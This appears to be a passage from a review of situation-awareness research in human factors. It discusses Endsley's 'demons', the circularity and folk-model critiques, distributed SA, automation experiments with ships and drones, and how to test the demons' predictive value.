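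| WAFOS | Working conditions and their effect on a person | Examine duty hours and simultaneous tasks |
| Attentional tunneling | State of a person | Record where she looks and estimate the cost of what she neglects |
| Errant mental model | State of a person | Ask her what the machine will do next |
| Out-of-the-loop syndrome | State of a person supervising automation | None that is fully independent |

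Out-of-the-loop syndrome, the last demon, cannot be identified separately from the loss of awareness it is supposed to explain, because its definition includes that loss. If an investigator writes that the operator lost track of the drone because she was out of the loop, the second half of the sentence repeats the first. A more informative explanation would be that the autopilot compensated for a weak motor and the screen did not show it. Errant mental models have a milder form of the same problem, since having a wrong idea of what a machine is doing is already a failure of comprehension.

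The mixture also means that several demons can be links in one chain. Suppose a drone operator misunderstands which mode an autopilot is in because the autopilot is complicated. Thinking all is well, she studies the video from one drone and stops checking the others. One coder might record complexity creep, another an errant mental model and a third attentional tunneling, and all three would be right. This is a serious problem for anyone counting causes, because the totals depend on where in the chain the coder stops. It matters less to designers, since each link is a chance to prevent the accident.

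Researchers also disagree about which level of situation awareness out-of-the-loop syndrome impairs. Stratmann and Boll place the problem at perception, whereas Endsley and Kiris found that automation mainly harmed comprehension. A ship experiment found the most harm at projection.

In that experiment, Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues had 16 students navigate a simulated cargo ship through a Danish fjord, once by hand and once on autopilot (*How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*). Half the students had more side tasks, such as memorising a four-digit number when a phone rang. The experimenters froze the simulation three times on each route and asked SAGAT questions.

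Both the autopilot and the higher workload reduced SA, and their effects added up, so busy students on autopilot did worst. If the autopilot had affected SA only by giving people less to do, it should have helped the busy students. This is better evidence than any count of accidents that two of the demons are separate, because the experimenters could change one condition while holding the other constant. But with eight people in each workload group, they could easily have missed an interaction between the two.

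The students on autopilot also did slightly better on a control question about buildings along the shore, though Müller-Plath and colleagues did not test that difference for statistical significance. These students seem to have kept looking around but stopped following the navigation.

They suggest that accident reports contain few failures of projection because people can say what they did not see but rarely report having failed to project. That is plausible, but their result does not establish it. The two projection questions asked for the distance to the next turning point and the change of course there. The chart display gave the distance, so a student could answer that question by reading a number. Students using the autopilot may have scored badly because they had stopped looking at the chart, which would be a failure of perception.

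### Can poor SA cause an accident?

The demons are supposed to cause accidents by causing poor SA. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, warned that the step from poor SA to accidents can be circular. An investigator may see an error, infer that the operator's SA was poor, and then give poor SA as the reason for the error. This explanation is inadequate because the only evidence for poor SA is the error that poor SA is meant to explain.

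In 2006, for example, the crew of a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. Saying that the pilots had lost SA only restates that they did not know which runway they were on. The NTSB found, more specifically, that the pilots had been talking about unrelated matters while taxiing, and that this contributed to their losing track of their position. Investigators could check the conversation on the cockpit recording.

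Flach developed the argument later that year in a conference paper published in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*. He compared SA to caloric, a substance that scientists once thought flowed from hot objects to cold ones. Caloric does not exist, but the calorie is still a useful unit. Measurements of SA might likewise be useful even if SA is not something in the head that causes people to act well or badly.

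Charles Billings of Ohio State University agreed in the same volume that SA should not be used to explain errors, but he thought it could help designers locate a problem. He used a distinction between ideal, attainable and actual SA. If experts regularly know less than the available information would allow, the fault lies in how the system presents the information or how people learn to use it. If even a perfect observer could not know enough, the designer has left something out. MCAS is an example of this, since no display showed pilots that it was acting.

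Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics in 2008 that researchers can measure SA separately from performance. This answers the charge of circularity for experiments, since participants in the ship experiment could get a low SAGAT score without running aground. The reply is much weaker for accident reports, because nobody stopped the real ship to question the officer. Flach's objection still holds there unless the investigator has other evidence of what the officer knew, such as a recording or a later interview.

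Measuring SA separately can also show that it matters less than expected. De Winter and Eisma (2024) cited work by Bakdash and colleagues in which measures of SA did not correlate well with performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) accuses de Winter and Eisma of picking evidence selectively. The moderate association in the meta-analysis of 87 studies suggests that SA matters, but that people often do well or badly for other reasons. The association also doesn't prove that better SA causes better performance, since a skilled operator may both know more and perform better.

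The circularity objection is weaker against most of the demons than against SA itself. For example, a designer can make a failing motor's icon larger and count how many failures operators miss before and after the change. The result would show whether misplaced salience matters without relying on the concept of SA. Flach himself thought SA was worthwhile as a description that could lead researchers to such links between design and performance.

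### Folk models and blame

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticized familiar psychological labels, using complacency as their main example. They argued that such labels replace one name with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence can prove them false, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to describe. They recommended that researchers pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to observable behavior.

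Parasuraman and colleagues defended SA, mental workload and trust in automation against these charges. They cited many experiments, along with behavioural, physiological and self-report measures. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* is too generous in saying that they "thoroughly debunked" the critique, because their reply is stronger against some of the charges than others.

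The first charge is mostly wrong about SA as researchers measure it, because analysts break SA down into questions with right answers, such as which drone must return first. But the charge is fair when an investigator offers "loss of SA" or "out of the loop" as a complete diagnosis.

Particular predictions can be proved false, and some have been. Automation was supposed to reduce SA, but SA improved among Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear operators. The charge that nothing could prove these ideas false applies better to the list as a whole, which is much harder to refute. When Stratmann and Boll found accidents that fitted no demon, they did not conclude that the list was wrong, and when the drone researchers met problems that seemed to be missing from it, they added three demons. A list that can always be extended can never be refuted, which is normal for a checklist and would be a serious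 defect only in a theory.

Dekker has since objected that a large number of studies proves little, because researchers who accept a concept collect their data in its terms. He is right about the number, but an experiment still tests the concept if its results could have contradicted it, as the nuclear experiment's results on automation did.

The reply hardly addresses the third charge, because good laboratory measures do not determine how other people use a term. Dekker's most troubling example is the criminal case over the *Queen of the North*, a Canadian ferry that struck an island and sank in 2006. Two passengers died, and a court convicted the navigating officer, Karl Lilgert, in 2013. Dekker argues that the prosecution succeeded by presenting SA as something the officer had a duty to maintain, and that researchers had supplied the idea.

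This overstates the concept's role. Lilgert was convicted of criminal negligence causing death, and mariners had a duty to keep a proper lookout long before anyone wrote about SA. The case gives investigators a reason to choose their words carefully, but a concept can contribute to an unfair conviction and still be sound.

Attributing an error to a particular demon can place less or more blame on the operator than simply finding that SA was lost. Misplaced salience draws attention to the designer, and fatigue may draw it to whoever wrote the duty roster. "Attentional tunneling" sounds like the operator's own failing, even when the display allowed one video to cover everything else. An investigator can limit this effect by also recording what held the operator's attention.

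### Does SA belong to people or to systems?

Neville Stanton and colleagues developed a different account, called distributed SA, in which awareness belongs to a whole system of people and equipment and emerges as they exchange information. They start from the observation that usually no one person has all the relevant knowledge. In a drone search, the technical operator knows the state of the batteries, the commander knows what the video shows, and the map records which ground the drones have covered. The team can succeed without anyone knowing everything, provided each person gets the right information in time.

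*Broken components versus broken systems* applies the idea in a reply to Dekker. It argues that he questions the whole concept of SA because he tacitly assumes one particular approach to it. If systems lose SA and people do not, it makes no sense to prosecute an officer for losing it.

Flach's conference paper supports part of this view with an example from Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. An ant's path across a beach may be complicated, but much of that complexity comes from the beach, so a theory of only the ant's internal workings would miss it.

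In a 2015 article, Endsley replied that these and other criticisms rest on misunderstandings of her model. She accepted that people use notes, displays and colleagues to keep track of a situation, but she called these sources of SA, since a computer that stores a number is not aware of anything. She also argued that if SA is distributed across a system, it would seem to be good enough as long as the information exists somewhere in that system. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, agreed with her about the critics' mistakes, but he was not a neutral judge, because he was one of the three who had replied to Dekker and Hollnagel.

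The USS Vincennes is a good test of the argument because its equipment recorded the airliner climbing while some of the crew reported a descent. Supporters of distributed SA need not accept the absurd conclusion that the ship had good SA as it shot down the airliner just because the correct information existed somewhere. They can say that the ship lost SA because the correct reading did not reach the people who needed it. Endsley would say that those people lost SA for the same reason, and both sides would want a better altitude display.

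Endsley's objection therefore succeeds only against a crude version of distributed SA. But her opponents' conclusion that a ship can be aware does not follow from their premise that knowledge is spread among people and machines.

The choice affects what researchers should measure. If software always recalls a drone with a low battery, the operator may not need to know its charge, and a SAGAT question about it would record a harmless failure. If she has five seconds to take control of a falling drone, her colleague's knowledge is of little use to her. Endsley's demons suit the second case better than the first, where a designer also has to ask whether information passes reliably between people and machines. The drone researchers added a demon, communication failure, that partly addresses this question.

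### What would make the list predictive

A useful first test would be to see whether independent raters find the same demons in the same accident. Simple agreement can mislead, because raters will sometimes agree by chance, especially if one demon is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases where the raters agree, and pₑ is the proportion where they would agree by chance. Suppose two investigators each choose the main demon in 100 accidents and agree on 60. If both choose WAFOS half the time and divide the rest equally among the other seven demons, they would agree on about 29 by chance. Kappa is then (0.60 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

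Neither Stratmann and Boll nor Baric and colleagues report testing whether raters agree on which demon was responsible. The drone project's reviewers judged only whether a simulated flight was problematic, not which demon caused the problem. Until someone shows that raters agree, a difference between two studies may come from the accidents or from the people who classified them.

A harder test would be to use the demons to predict a new system's problems before it is tested. Suppose a team predicts 20 specific problems, and testing then reveals 12, including eight that the team predicted. Then 40% of the predictions were correct, and the team predicted two-thirds of the problems found. Both figures are necessary, because a team could predict nearly every problem by claiming that every demon will affect every operator.

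Researchers have done part of this. Müller-Plath and colleagues correctly predicted that high workload and an autopilot would each reduce SA, but that is a broad prediction about two demons. Several of the drone researchers' more specific predictions also came true and others did not, but nobody scored the complete set.

The list should also do better than the general checklists that software designers already use. The best known is Jakob Nielsen's set of ten usability principles. One principle is to keep the system's status visible, which should help with out-of-the-loop syndrome. Another is to let people recognise information rather than recall it, which is close to advice against memory traps. A designer who knows these principles might find most of the same problems without having heard of the demons.

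Neither these accident studies nor the drone project compared the demons with another checklist. In a fair comparison, similar teams would predict problems with the same prototype, some using the demons, some using Nielsen's principles and some using no list. Operators would then use the prototype in realistic conditions, and researchers who did not know which team had made each prediction would check the predictions against what went wrong. The demons ought to have the clearest advantage in predicting problems that develop during long periods of supervision, such as a drone changing mode while the operator is watching another one.
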